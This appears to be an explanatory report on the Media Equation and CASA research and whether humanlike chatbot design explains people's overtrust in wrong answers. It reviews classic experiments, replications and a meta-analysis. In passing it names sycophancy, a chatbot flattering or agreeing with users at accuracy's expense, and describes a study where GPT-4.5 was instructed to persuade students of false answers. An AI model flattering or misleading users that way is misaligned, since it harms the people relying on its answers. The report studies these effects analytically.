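# The Media Equation and overtrust in humanlike chatbots

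## What is the Media Equation, and what counts as believing a chatbot too much?

The Media Equation is the claim that people automatically treat computers, television and other media as they treat real people and places, regardless of what they know about the machine. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford University, proposed it in the 1990s, when a typical computer showed text and a few buttons. More than a billion people now use chatbots that write "I", offer thanks and apologies, and ask what else they can help with. People often accept these chatbots' wrong answers, and the Media Equation offers one explanation.

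Mark Pollard, an Australian author and marketing strategist, relied on OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, to find out whether he needed a visa for Chile. Its answer, that he did not, was wrong, and he was stranded at the airport and missed his conference. The OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025), an entry in the intergovernmental body's monitor of AI incidents, describes the case. These facts do not show why he believed the answer. ChatGPT's friendly, confident manner or its earlier good answers may have persuaded him, or he may have found it too much trouble to look up the rules.

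Mery Caldass, a Spanish influencer, had a similar experience on her way to Puerto Rico. She asked ChatGPT whether she needed a visa, and it answered no, which was true but incomplete. According to NDTV's *ChatGPT's Wrong Advice Leaves Influencer Couple Stranded At Airport*, airline staff would not let her and her boyfriend board without an ESTA, the online authorisation that the United States requires of visitors who don't need a visa. Caldass said that she sometimes insulted the chatbot and, as quoted in Samaa TV's *Influencer couple denied boarding after relying on AI for visa advice*, that "this must be revenge". If she meant it, she was attributing a grudge to software, which is a clear social response. But she said it after the answer had failed her, so the remark is poor evidence of why she had accepted the answer.

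### The claim

Reeves and Nass (1996) argued in *The Media Equation* that "media equal real life" and cited thirty-five studies in support. They took findings about how people treat one another, replaced one of the people with a computer or a screen, and ran the experiments again. The research programme that does this with computers is called Computers Are Social Actors (CASA). In one of its experiments, people rated a computer more kindly when they entered the ratings on that same computer than when they used another one across the room.

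Reeves and Nass attributed such results to evolution. For nearly all of human history, they argued, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people didn't need a habit of checking. They thought a few social cues were enough to trigger a social response. Social cues are features that people usually meet in other people, such as a name, a voice, the word "I", praise or turn-taking. They reported the effect in every group they had tested, including technology experts. They thought people could override the response by thinking about it, but that this takes effort and tends to fail when someone is tired or busy with something else.

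Researchers have changed how they use the word "anthropomorphism". In *Computers Are Social Actors*, the abstract of a Stanford seminar talk, Nass (1992) described people with computer experience as showing anthropomorphism. Four years later, Reeves and Nass defined it as the mistaken belief that an object is human, called it rare, and denied that it was the basis of their results. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) argued instead that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly, meaning that a familiar cue triggers a habit and they don't stop to ask whether it fits. Someone who thanks a chatbot while knowing that it has no feelings is therefore an example of the Media Equation, but not of anthropomorphism as Reeves and Nass defined it. Most researchers now use "anthropomorphism" more loosely, to mean attributing any human quality to something that is not human, and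 the rest of this report follows that usage.

In discussing the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of good conversation, Reeves and Nass remarked that computers obey the rule of truthfulness pretty well. Computers may be tactless, they wrote, "but at least they tell the truth". They were not concerned with people accepting false statements from a computer. Their assumption no longer holds for chatbots, so using the Media Equation to study chatbots' errors extends it beyond its original scope.

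### How a chatbot comes to sound like a person

Today's chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which developers first train to predict text, using an enormous body of writing mostly by people, and then tune to answer users. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many different characters through prediction, and that tuning draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. In much of this tuning, people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. Some developers also train for temperament. Anthropic aims to give its chatbot Claude traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, according to a statement quoted in RLHF Book's lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*. Finally, the company or the user supplies written instructions that set the persona's name, role or tone. Since December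 2025, ChatGPT's users have been able to turn its warmth and enthusiasm up or down, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, describes these settings as changing the chatbot's "vibe" but not its capabilities.

In *Persona selection model*, Anthropic describes humanlike behaviour as the default result of training and admits that it "wouldn't know how to train an AI assistant that's not human-like". This makes it hard for experiments to include a neutral chatbot for comparison. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat for about four minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed not to claim human characteristics. Almost 68% still rated it somewhat or completely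 humanlike. An experiment that compares a "humanlike" chatbot with a "plain" one usually compares many social cues with somewhat fewer, so a small difference between the two does not mean that the cues they share have no effect.

### Four things that studies often mix

Seeing a chatbot as humanlike is a judgement about what it resembles. It often comes with social presence, the feeling of dealing with another intelligent being. Liking or trusting a chatbot is an attitude towards the whole system. Credibility is how believable a person finds a source or a message. For wrong answers, the credibility of the message matters most, such as whether a person believes a particular visa rule or dose of medicine. Reliance is acting on an answer or adopting it as one's own.

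Research on automation has long distinguished trust from reliance. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people seeking health information, treats trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as a decision people make case by case. Reliance has the advantage of being observable, at least in a laboratory. Ordinary chat logs are less helpful. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they record what users type next but mostly don't show users' private beliefs or later decisions.

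Surveys mostly measure trust as an attitude. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that between 63% and 70% of respondents trusted LLMs at least somewhat for information on elections, public services, climate change, legal matters and health, and 38% did so for personal relationships. These are large numbers for subjects where errors can do harm, but they don't show that anyone believes chatbots too much. A respondent who trusts chatbots "somewhat" about health might check every answer, and some trust is justified in a system that is usually right.

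These distinctions matter because the four don't rise and fall together. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied the warmth, competence and empathy of chatbots across more than 2,000 interactions with 115 participants. Warmth predicted both trust and how humanlike people found the chatbot. Competence predicted trust but not perceived humanlikeness, so a chatbot can apparently earn trust without seeming more human. People can also rely more on the source they trust less. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, partly because of social barriers to approaching the experts.

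*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that students often adopted a chatbot's answer despite rating its advice poorly. In the first experiment, undergraduates discussed five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer. For one group, the assigned answer was false on each of the first four questions, and the students saw the correct answer after every conversation. At the end, they rated the assistant 2.5 out of 7 on whether they would follow its advice in a real situation. On the fifth question, however, 61% had adopted its answer, compared with the roughly 40% expected from chance switching. For each student, the researchers had chosen a fifth question on which that student felt least sure. This probably explains much of the result, since students could distrust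 the assistant and still have no confident answer of their own. The ratings also came after the fifth conversation and its feedback, so students may have thought slightly better of the assistant when they chose their answer.

### Measuring overtrust

Overtrust means believing a system more than its accuracy warrants. Most studies measure it by whether people accept wrong answers, and many call it overreliance. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that overreliance is a behaviour rather than a feeling. A programmer who accepts LLM-written code with a security hole has over-relied, even if the programmer felt uneasy about it. One accepted error does not show bad judgement, since accepting answers unchecked can be reasonable when most are right and checking takes a lot of effort. Judging overreliance therefore requires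 looking at the pattern over many answers, including the right ones.

Suppose an assistant gives two groups of users 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. The content is the same for both groups, but one gets it in a plain style and the other in a humanlike style.

| | Plain style | Humanlike style |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 70 (87.5%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 8 (40%) | 14 (70%) |
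| Discernment | 47.5 points | 25 points |
| Correct in the end | 82 | 82 |

The last row assumes that users who reject a wrong answer go on to find the right one, and that users who reject a right answer end up wrong. Both groups then finish with 82 correct answers. The plain group accepted 70 right answers and rejected 12 wrong ones, and the humanlike group accepted 76 and rejected 6. A researcher who compared only final scores would report that style made no difference, even though the humanlike group accepted 70% of the wrong answers it saw and the plain group accepted 40%.

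Discernment, the gap between how much a person believes true statements and how much they believe false ones, falls by almost half here. Part of the reason is that acceptance of right answers began at 87.5% and had little room to rise, so anything that made people readier to accept any answer, right or wrong, would have narrowed the gap.

Whether the humanlike style did harm depends on what happens after users reject an answer. If *R* is the number of right answers accepted, *W* the number of wrong answers accepted, and *s* the share of rejected wrong answers that users replace with the right one, the final number correct is *R* + *s*(20 − *W*). The groups tie when *s* is 1. When *s* is one half, the plain group ends with 76 correct and the humanlike group with 79, even though the humanlike group was more credulous. The harm done by each kind of mistake also matters. Each group misjudges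 18 answers, but the plain group's mistakes are mostly right answers rejected (10 of the 18) and the humanlike group's are mostly wrong answers accepted (14 of the 18). With visas, rejecting a right answer may lead to a pointless application, while accepting a wrong one can leave a traveler in Pollard's position at the airport.

Real discernment can be lower than in the example. On the fifth question in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students across all groups adopted the assistant's answer 76% of the time when it was true and 82% of the time when it was false, a difference well within what chance could produce. The model had been instructed to persuade them, and they found the questions hard, so this result is closer to a worst case than to ordinary chatbot use.

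### The explanation as a chain

The Media Equation does not explain overtrust on its own. In the full explanation, a social cue in the chatbot's language triggers a social response, that response makes the answer seem more credible, and the added credibility leads people to accept wrong answers. Reeves and Nass argued for the first step. The other two extend their argument, and each of the three can fail separately.

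Humanlike cues may not produce a response. In a further experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave 2,400 people in six countries different versions of the same chatbot. The most humanlike version had a human name, emoji, an informal tone, uneven response times and a warm manner with follow-up questions. Overall, users rated it about 0.4 points more humanlike than the plainest version on a five-point scale, but the researchers found no significant effect in Egypt, India or Japan, where each version had only about 100 users. Ratings of humanlikeness are an imperfect test of the Media Equation, which predicts social behaviour whether or not people would call the machine humanlike. The number of messages people sent is a better test, and it did increase.

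People may also respond socially to a chatbot without finding it more credible. In the same experiment, the humanlike design did not change how competent or intelligent people thought the chatbot was. Participants could also entrust it with up to 100 points in a game with real incentives, and they gave the most and least humanlike versions practically the same amount. The chats were short and covered everyday topics such as food, and entrusting points is different from believing a statement, so the result does not show how people would respond to wrong answers. It is, however, consistent with the fact that people often disbelieve other people, such as chatty salesmen. Treating a chatbot like a person should raise its credibility only if it resembles the sort of person one believes.

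Finally, how credible people find an answer may not decide what they do with it. Someone can believe an answer and still check it because a flight depends on it, while the students who rated their assistant 2.5 out of 7 accepted its answers anyway. Even if every link holds, the whole chain may be weak. If each of the three links were a correlation of 0.4, which is respectable in psychology, and nothing else connected cue and acceptance, the correlation between them would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.06.

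People can also accept wrong answers for reasons outside the chain. The machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that machines are more objective and accurate than people, leads users to believe a chatbot because it is not a person. Processing fluency, the ease with which a reader takes in a message, can make a well-written sentence seem true whoever or whatever produced it. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy, is harder to classify because flattery is a social cue, but users can believe an answer that repeats what they already thought without responding socially to the chatbot. To separate these routes, an experimenter has to keep the wrong answer fixed, change only how it is delivered, and also count how many right answers people accept.

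## What did Reeves and Nass find about who gets believed?

Reeves and Nass repeated experiments that had been done with people, replacing one person with a computer or a television. They counted their version a success if its results matched the original's.

A match of this kind shows that people follow the same rule with a computer as with a person, but not that they follow it as strongly. Testing this requires a second group who deal with a human, or think they do, through the same screen. *The Media Equation and team formation* (Johnson and Gardner, 2007) reviews several experiments that added such a group. In one, people who thought their partner was a computer found it as likeable and cooperative as others found a supposed human, and made as many jokes to it. But they showed less amusement, made fewer sociable comments and spent less time on the task, so the slogan "media equal real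 life" overstates the results.

### The politeness experiment

People usually describe someone's performance more kindly when that person asks than when a third party does. To test whether people are as polite to computers, Reeves and Nass recruited daily computer users and sat them, one at a time, at a workstation that displayed only text and buttons.

The session began with a lesson in which the computer displayed twenty facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. After each fact, participants marked how much they already knew about it. The experimenters said these answers would decide which facts came next, which made the lesson feel like an exchange, but everyone got the same twenty in the same order. Participants then took a test of twelve multiple-choice questions. The computer went through the results, told everyone they had got the same eight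 questions right, and praised its own teaching with lines such as "this computer performed extremely well", never calling itself "I". Finally, participants rated the session on adjectives such as "accurate", "competent" and "friendly". Half did so on the computer that had taught them, and half on an identical one across the room.

Those who stayed at the first computer gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10, and those who moved gave it 4.5. Heyselaar (2023) summarises these original figures in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, which reports a repeat of the experiment with a larger sample. The ratings given at the first computer also varied less from person to person, as expected if most people there were being polite.

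Only ten people rated the teaching in each group. With groups that small, a difference must be nearly a full standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread, to be statistically significant. Significant results from small experiments therefore tend to overestimate the true effect, which was probably smaller than 1.1 points here.

Further versions of the experiment gave the same pattern. People were franker on a paper questionnaire than on the computer that had taught them, and they were no more polite to a computer with a spoken voice than to one that used text. All the participants denied that they would ever soften a judgement to please a computer, and none said they had been thinking of the programmer. Those who used two computers assumed that the same programmer had written the software for both, so politeness towards the programmer would have affected their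 answers equally on either machine. Reeves and Nass concluded that the response was unconscious.

If Reeves and Nass were right that people were being polite to the computer, the experiment is weak evidence about belief, because polite people say kinder things than they think. People who called the first computer accurate and competent may not have thought it was, and the ratings from across the room are a better guide to their opinion. The session did include false statements, since the test questions had no right answers and the computer's marks were made up. But the researchers asked people only to rate the computer, not whether they believed their marks.

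Reeves and Nass advised companies not to let a product collect its own evaluations. The advice also applies to chatbot research today, because trust ratings collected in the chat window may reflect politeness as well as trust.

### Which computers seemed competent

Other experiments addressed credibility more directly by varying the kind of person the computer resembled. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) used a personality test to select 48 dominant or submissive people, and randomly paired each with a dominant or submissive computer. Each participant worked with the computer on the Desert Survival Problem, in which people imagine being stranded in a desert and rank a dozen items by their importance for survival.

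Both versions of the computer conveyed the same information. The dominant one used assertions and commands, displayed high confidence and always went first, while the submissive one used questions and suggestions, displayed low confidence and went second. In an example from Reeves and Nass, the dominant version told the user to "definitely rate the flashlight higher", and the submissive version began the same advice with "perhaps".

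People judged the computer more competent when its manner matched their own, and the match accounted for about a fifth of the variation in their ratings. A confident manner raised ratings from dominant people and lowered them from submissive ones, so the experiment does not suggest that chatbots convince people simply by sounding sure of themselves. Neither manner did significantly better overall, but with 24 people per version, the researchers could easily have missed a modest overall advantage for confidence. They measured what people thought of the computer and did not report whether anyone took its advice.

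People applied gender stereotypes to computers based on voice alone, and found some computers less credible as a result. Nass, Moon and Green (1997) had 40 people work with computers whose only sign of gender was a male or female voice, and did not hide where the voices came from. People rated the female-voiced tutor as more informative about love and relationships, and the male-voiced one as more informative about technology. They also found praise more convincing in a male voice. The tutor ratings show how people judged the source, while the finding about praise is closer to showing whether they believed a message.

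### When the source changed the message

Reeves and Nass showed viewers the same taped news stories and comedies on televisions, changing only the labels on the sets. Half the viewers watched both tapes on one set labelled "News and Entertainment Television". The other half watched the news on a set labelled "News Television" and the comedies on another labelled "Entertainment Television". Viewers of the specialist sets rated the news as more interesting, important and informative, the comedies as more relaxing and somewhat funnier, and the picture as clearer. Reeves and Nass thought people had treated the sets as they treat human specialists.

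These viewers were judging content, but a story can seem important and informative without seeming more likely to be true. The effect may not be social, either. People expect a bread knife to cut bread better than a general-purpose knife without thinking of it as an expert, and viewers may have expected a specialized television to work better in the same way. This would explain why the picture seemed clearer at least as well as a social response would, since picture quality is a property of televisions and not of human specialists.

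Experiments on praise tested more directly whether people accepted a message. In the 1992 talk, Nass reported that experienced computer users apply to computers the familiar rule that praise of others is more valid than praise of oneself. Nass, Steuer and colleagues (1993), in *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia*, reported that minimal cues were enough to produce the effect. In experiments of this type, a computer teaches a lesson, and then either the same "speaker" or a different one praises the teaching. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, describe a version that varied the voice and the machine separately. Changing the voice affected how accurate and fair people found the praise more than changing the machine did.

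Here the researchers did measure what people thought of the content. People applied the same social rule to a computer as they would to a job applicant, and were less ready to believe it when it praised itself.

### Taking the computer's advice

Only one of these experiments recorded whether people adopted a computer's answers. *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) had 56 students rank the twelve desert items alone, discuss each item with a computer and then rank them again. The researchers generated the computer's ranking from the student's own, without regard to survival value, so that every student faced the same amount of disagreement. An item the student had put second might come out fifth, for example. The computer's comments on the items were also the same for everyone.

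The researchers varied two things that make people feel part of a team. They told half the students that they and the computer formed the "blue team", and the other half that each was a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Independently of this, they told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that they would be evaluated only on their own work.

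The team name had no detectable effect. Students who expected to share an evaluation thought the computer's information was better, said they were more open to its influence, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. The shared evaluation accounted for about 17% of the variation in how close students' final rankings were to the computer's.

This is the closest the experiments came to showing overtrust, because students moved towards a ranking that the researchers had produced without regard to its merit. But the students were not responding to anything humanlike about the computer, because its words were identical in every group. A shared evaluation also gives a student a practical reason to seek agreement, and may suggest that the experimenters think the computer competent. The name was the more purely social cue, and it failed. The researchers measured only how close students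 came to the computer's ranking, not whether the students' own rankings got better or worse, so the experiment cannot show whether students told good advice from bad.

In *Social Aspects of Human-Technology Interaction*, a later set of lecture slides, Nass listed "attitudes vs. behaviors" and "U.S. only" among the deficiencies of the Media Equation. The slides then describe experiments that addressed both. After a computer had helped people with a web search, they did more work on a tedious colour-ranking task when that computer asked for help than when another one did. In Japan, the result depended on whether the second computer was the same brand as the first, and Nass concluded that people there treated the brand as a group. These experiments measured how much effort people made to help a computer, not whether they believed it.

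### Inherited response or learned habit

Reeves and Nass argued that people evolved to err on the side of treating something as human when they are unsure whether it is. They used a frightening film to illustrate the downside of overriding such a response. Viewers can calm themselves by repeating that it is only a movie, but they are frightened first, and the reminders make the plot hard to follow.

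Reeves and Nass wrote that "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic" to reject the idea that participants had knowingly pretended the computer was a person. They meant that people automatically believe someone is there. That is different from believing what that someone says, so the quote doesn't explain why people accept wrong answers.

Nass and Moon took the idea of mindlessness from the psychologist Ellen Langer. As Johnson and Gardner explain it, a familiar script draws people's attention away from signs that it doesn't fit. Computers cue these scripts by using words, by giving replies that depend on what the user has just done, and by filling roles such as tutor that people used to fill. Nass and Moon saw several kinds of mindlessness in the experiments. They attributed gender stereotyping to the overuse of social categories, politeness to overlearned behaviour, and the specialist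 television results to premature commitment, in which people accept a label at first sight and don't reconsider it.

Participants denied treating the computer as a person. This is the main evidence that they responded mindlessly rather than out of anthropomorphism, in the strict sense of a sincere belief that a machine has human qualities. Their denials are imperfect evidence, since people may be embarrassed or may disown a vague impression when asked about it directly. Kim and Sundar, in *Anthropomorphism of computers* (2012), questioned whether anthropomorphism has to be a conscious belief. If it doesn't, the two explanations are harder to separate.

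An evolved response should last as long as human brains stay much the same, but a habit learned from dealing with other people could weaken in a generation that grows up with talking machines. At least some of the findings must reflect learning, because people cannot have evolved an opinion about whether men know more about computers.

### What the account predicts for chatbots

Lombard and Xu complain that the original account has no explicit propositions to test. Researchers therefore have to infer its predictions about chatbots from the experiments and the proposed mechanism. Four of those predictions are relevant when a chatbot gives a wrong answer.

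If people were polite to a workstation that never said "I", they should respond socially to any chatbot, even one instructed to be plain. A warmer tone may then add little, just as adding a voice did not make people more polite. Lombard and Xu, however, rank language below faces and human-sounding voices. They say it cannot be relied on to produce a social response by itself, and they expect warm, informal wording to have more effect than formal wording. The effect of one cue may also depend on another. In a telephone auction described in Nass's slides, the effect of saying "I" depended on whether the voice was recorded or synthetic.

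Knowing that a chatbot is a machine should not keep people from trusting it too much. Participants in the politeness experiment all knew they were using a computer, and they were polite to it anyway. A notice that the user is talking to an AI should therefore do little, because users already know this. On this account, a warning could work if it made people stop and think just as they decide whether to accept an answer, but it would work poorly on people who are tired or busy.

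Experience with computers should not help, and it may make people more susceptible. Johnson and Gardner cite an earlier experiment on flattery in which experienced computer users responded more socially than novices, perhaps because familiar tasks take less attention. But Heyselaar points out that the original participants, in the 1990s, had mostly used computers for email and word processing and were not used to computers that behaved socially. Their results are weak evidence about people who have used a chatbot for years and have caught it in dozens of errors.

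The personal qualities a chatbot appears to have should affect how much people believe it. Medical answers should seem more credible from a chatbot presented as a medical specialist than from a general assistant, even if the answers are the same. An answer should also impress people more when a second chatbot with a different name endorses it than when the first endorses its own answer, even if one model produces both. A chatbot that boasts, or whose manner irritates a particular user, should seem less credible than one that does neither.

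### The missing premise

None of these predictions implies that people will believe chatbots too much, because the rules people apply to one another include rules about when to doubt.

Johnson and Gardner found a case in which a social response seems to have reduced belief. They assigned 60 students to work alone, in a team of humans, or in a team that included a computer. Among the experienced computer users, those with a computer on their team rated its information lower than the others did, and changed their rankings to be less like the computer's. Johnson and Gardner suggest that people can be harder on a disappointing member of their own group than on an outsider. If so, these students rejected the computer's answers because they saw it as a teammate. This explanation makes the Media Equation harder to refute, since both following a computer teammate and rejecting it would count as evidence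 for the theory.

The effect of seeing a chatbot as a person also depends on how much people would have believed it if they had seen it as a tool, like a reference book. Suppose a share *q* of users respond to the chatbot as a person. If people accept answers from that sort of person at a rate *p* and from a tool at a rate *t*, the social response changes overall acceptance by *q*(*p* − *t*). Even a very common social response therefore lowers belief if people trust tools more than they trust people. For example, with *q* at 90%, *p* at 70% and *t* at 75%, acceptance falls by 4.5 percentage points.

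Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested whether people respond to the computer itself or to someone behind it. They told some participants that they were dealing with computers and others that they were dealing with the programmers. In Reeves and Nass's account of such an experiment, people who had programmers in mind rated the machine as less competent and less friendly. The wording may have contributed, since the computer called itself "I" in that version and "this computer" in the other, but a human source did not make the session more credible.

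A social response to chatbots doesn't by itself explain overtrust. One possible explanation is that people believe whoever speaks to them unless they have a reason to doubt. Another is that chatbots display the traits of people who are usually believed, such as expertise or a manner that suits the listener. Under the first explanation, people should tend to believe any chatbot that can hold a conversation, however dull its persona, whereas under the second, belief should vary with the persona, the topic and the user.

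Both premises have trouble explaining how users respond to errors they know about. People tend to stop listening to a human adviser after catching several mistakes, so if they treated a chatbot the same way, it should lose credibility too. When Jones and colleagues paired students with an assistant that made such mistakes, the students rated its advice poorly, but most of them still adopted its next answer.

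## Do people still treat computers as social actors?

In 2022, Heyselaar closely replicated an experiment that had once shown people being polite to a computer. Students at Radboud University in the Netherlands took the same computer lesson on American life and then rated it. The replication had 132 participants, compared with twenty in the original comparison, and did not find the politeness effect. The 74 who rated the session on the computer that had taught them gave it an average of 5.7, as did the 58 who rated it on an identical computer next door. In the original, ratings at the teaching computer had also varied less from person to person, but the replication did not find this difference either.

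The original politeness effect was about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Heyselaar's result is compatible with an effect of up to about 0.3 standard deviations. People may therefore still be slightly polite to desktop computers, but the effect is no longer close to its original size.

### Why the effect disappeared

Heyselaar thinks people treat computers as social actors only while the technology is new. In the early 1990s, a computer that taught and gave feedback was a novelty, and people tend to rate new technology generously until they get used to it. Heyselaar cites research in which children learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage disappeared after three weeks. In another study, people chatted with a social chatbot over three weeks and liked it less with each conversation. If Heyselaar is right, people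 may stop treating chatbots as social actors within a generation.

But novelty alone can't explain the original result. Both groups had learned from the same unfamiliar kind of computer, so being impressed by new technology should have raised both sets of ratings. Novelty could explain the difference between the groups only if it also made people more polite to the computer.

An earlier study that failed to find the effect with handheld computers is also hard to reconcile with this reading. Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002), in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, had 25 people perform seven tasks on one of four handheld computers or a smartphone. None had used a handheld computer before, so novelty should have made them polite. Instead, they reported fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present. Their performance on the tasks explained their opinions much better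 than the device's presence did. The evidence is weak because so few people were spread over five devices, and Goldstein and colleagues wanted further tests before drawing firm conclusions.

Researchers also risk classifying a technology as novel or familiar after seeing the results. Heyselaar counts a robot in 2016 as novel but robots in 2021 as familiar. Heyselaar also counts a text chatbot from 2003 as familiar, although far fewer people had talked to a chatbot then than have now. It would be fairer to measure each participant's experience with the technology before the experiment.

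Heyselaar suggests another explanation, that people now assume their devices are connected. If the students thought the second computer would share their ratings with the first, both groups may have been polite. The averages fit this idea quite well, since 5.7 is close to the polite group's 5.6 in the original and well above the franker group's 4.5. But students in another country thirty years later may have liked the lesson more. Telling participants that the computers are not connected would be an easy way to test Heyselaar's explanation.

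Connected devices may also have changed whom people respond to. Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer itself, not to an unseen programmer. But Hong and Sundar (2011), in *Social Responses to Computers in Cloud Computing Environment*, found that people using cloud services, which run on a company's remote machines, focus on the provider when they judge the system. For these users, moving to the computer next door would not feel like talking to someone else. Nor would switching devices feel that way to chatbot users, because ChatGPT is the same chatbot on a phone and on a laptop. To repeat the politeness experiment with a chatbot, researchers would have to vary who asks for the rating, for example the chatbot or an unrelated survey company.

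The original result may also have been an accident of small samples. With ten people in each group, an experiment would detect a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations only about one time in ten, and when it did, the effect would look at least three times its real size. But if there were no effect, chance would produce a gap as large as the original one less than once in 300 tries, and other versions of the experiment gave the same pattern. An inflated estimate of a real but modest effect therefore seems more likely than a pure fluke. Either of the other explanations could also be partly right, since people may have been a little polite in the 1990s and, by 2022, either less polite or polite to both computers.

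People who have stopped flattering a computer may still believe what it tells them, so the loss of the politeness effect matters less for overtrust than it may seem.

### Two revisions of the theory

Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) proposed a revision in *Building a Stronger CASA*, before Heyselaar's replication. They argue that people no longer depend on social scripts learned from other people, because they have had time to learn scripts for machines. The share of American households with a computer, they note, rose from under 40% in 1997 to over 80% in 2016. People may apply these newer scripts just as mindlessly. For example, someone might leave "please" out of a command to a voice assistant without ever having decided to.

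Gambino and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation for the experiments that found no social responses. Participants may have noticed that they were dealing with a machine and deliberately treated it like one. Distracting participants should distinguish the two explanations. People who are deliberately treating a chatbot as a machine should start responding to it socially again when distracted, while people following a machine script should not.

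The revision is hard to refute without such a test, because a researcher could attribute any social response to a human script and any missing response to a machine script. To make a testable prediction, the researcher would have to write down the machine script in advance and show that people with more experience of the machine follow it more closely.

A machine script could also lead to overtrust. Someone who uses a chatbot daily may have learned to ask a question, copy the answer and move on, without responding to the chatbot socially. Another user may have learned to check anything that involves money. On this view, whether people accept a wrong answer depends on what they learned from using earlier chatbots, and much less on how human the current one sounds.

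Nientimp, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *One size fits all*, tested whether a few days with a robot change how people see and treat it. They gave 32 people a small robot called Cozmo to use at home for at least twenty minutes a day over three days. Before and after, participants chose from sets of objects, such as two blue pens and one black one, and were told that the robot would pick next. Taking a blue pen leaves the robot a choice of colour, so the researchers counted it as considerate. After three days, people found Cozmo more humanlike but were no more considerate towards it.

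Participants may have thought a robot has no use for a pen, so in a further experiment Nientimp and colleagues used objects that people had judged equally valuable to humans and robots. Participants were more considerate overall than in earlier studies, but the new objects did not make them more considerate towards a robot presented as humanlike. Three days is too short to test for a script that takes years to learn. But the rise in perceived humanlikeness does not fit the idea that familiarity quickly makes machines seem less like people, and it shows again that people can see a machine as more human without treating it better.

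Lombard and Xu instead revise the theory by ranking the cues. Their primary cues are a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice, and a human or animal shape. They argue that any one of these is enough to produce a social response. Secondary cues, which include language, size, motion and a machine-sounding voice, are neither necessary nor sufficient. Lombard and Xu suggest that a water bottle labelled "drink me" may get more of a social reaction than one labelled "drink it", though a label is a weak cue.

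This seems to make a text chatbot unlikely to prompt a social response. But Lombard and Xu also say that interactivity should be enough on its own, and every chatbot replies to what the user has just written. Their account predicts that people will respond socially even to a plain chatbot, and that adding a face or a human voice will strengthen this response more than friendlier wording will. Heyselaar's result seems to conflict with the claim about interactivity, since the computer tutor responded to each answer and people were still no politer to it. Lombard and Xu could reply that feedback on a quiz is too little interaction to count, but they would then need to say how much is enough.

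The ranking can be tested. It would be wrong if, for example, friendlier wording regularly produced a stronger social response than a face or a human voice did.

Other parts of the account are harder to refute. Lombard and Xu treat the unease people feel at an almost-human machine as a strong social response, so attraction and revulsion both count in the theory's favour. They also say that individual differences and context can change the response, so they can readily explain a cue that has no effect. A face that produced no response in a large and varied group of people would be good evidence against their theory.

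### People compared with machines

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent synthesis comparing how people respond to artificial agents and to other people. It covers 162 studies in which participants dealt with either an agent or a human who performed equally well, and it pools results from 146 of them. The agents included robots, virtual characters and chatbots, and in some studies the participants only imagined the encounter. The table shows differences in standard deviations, and a negative number means a lower score for the artificial agent. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

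| Response | Agent minus human | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Trust reported by participants | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Adapting to the partner, including taking advice | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 |
| Social presence | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 |
| Likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Helping and sharing | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |

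These figures are further evidence that media do not quite equal real life. People were clearly less generous to agents than to humans and felt less guilt about treating agents badly. This fits the absence of a politeness effect, since there is little sense in softening a judgement to spare the feelings of something that has none. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people see as much practical value in agents as in humans but do not value agents in the same way for their own sake.

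Trust is the exception most relevant to wrong answers. On average, people were as willing to rely on an agent as on a human. The evidence is strong for people's behaviour but ambiguous for the trust they reported, which may be slightly lower for agents.

However, Zhou and colleagues chose studies in which the agent and the human performed equally well, so trusting them equally was reasonable and does not count as overtrust. Participants may have been responding socially to the agent, or they may have noticed that its advice was as good as the human's. The results also varied between studies, which the average does not show.

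People trusted agents as much as humans but thought them less competent, perhaps partly because different studies measured trust and competence. The competence gap was medium to large for physical robots but small for virtual agents, and it was not statistically significant when the agent and the human looked alike. The gap is therefore probably smaller for a chatbot in a text window than the average in the table. The researchers searched the literature in February 2024, so few of the agents can have been chatbots as fluent as today's.

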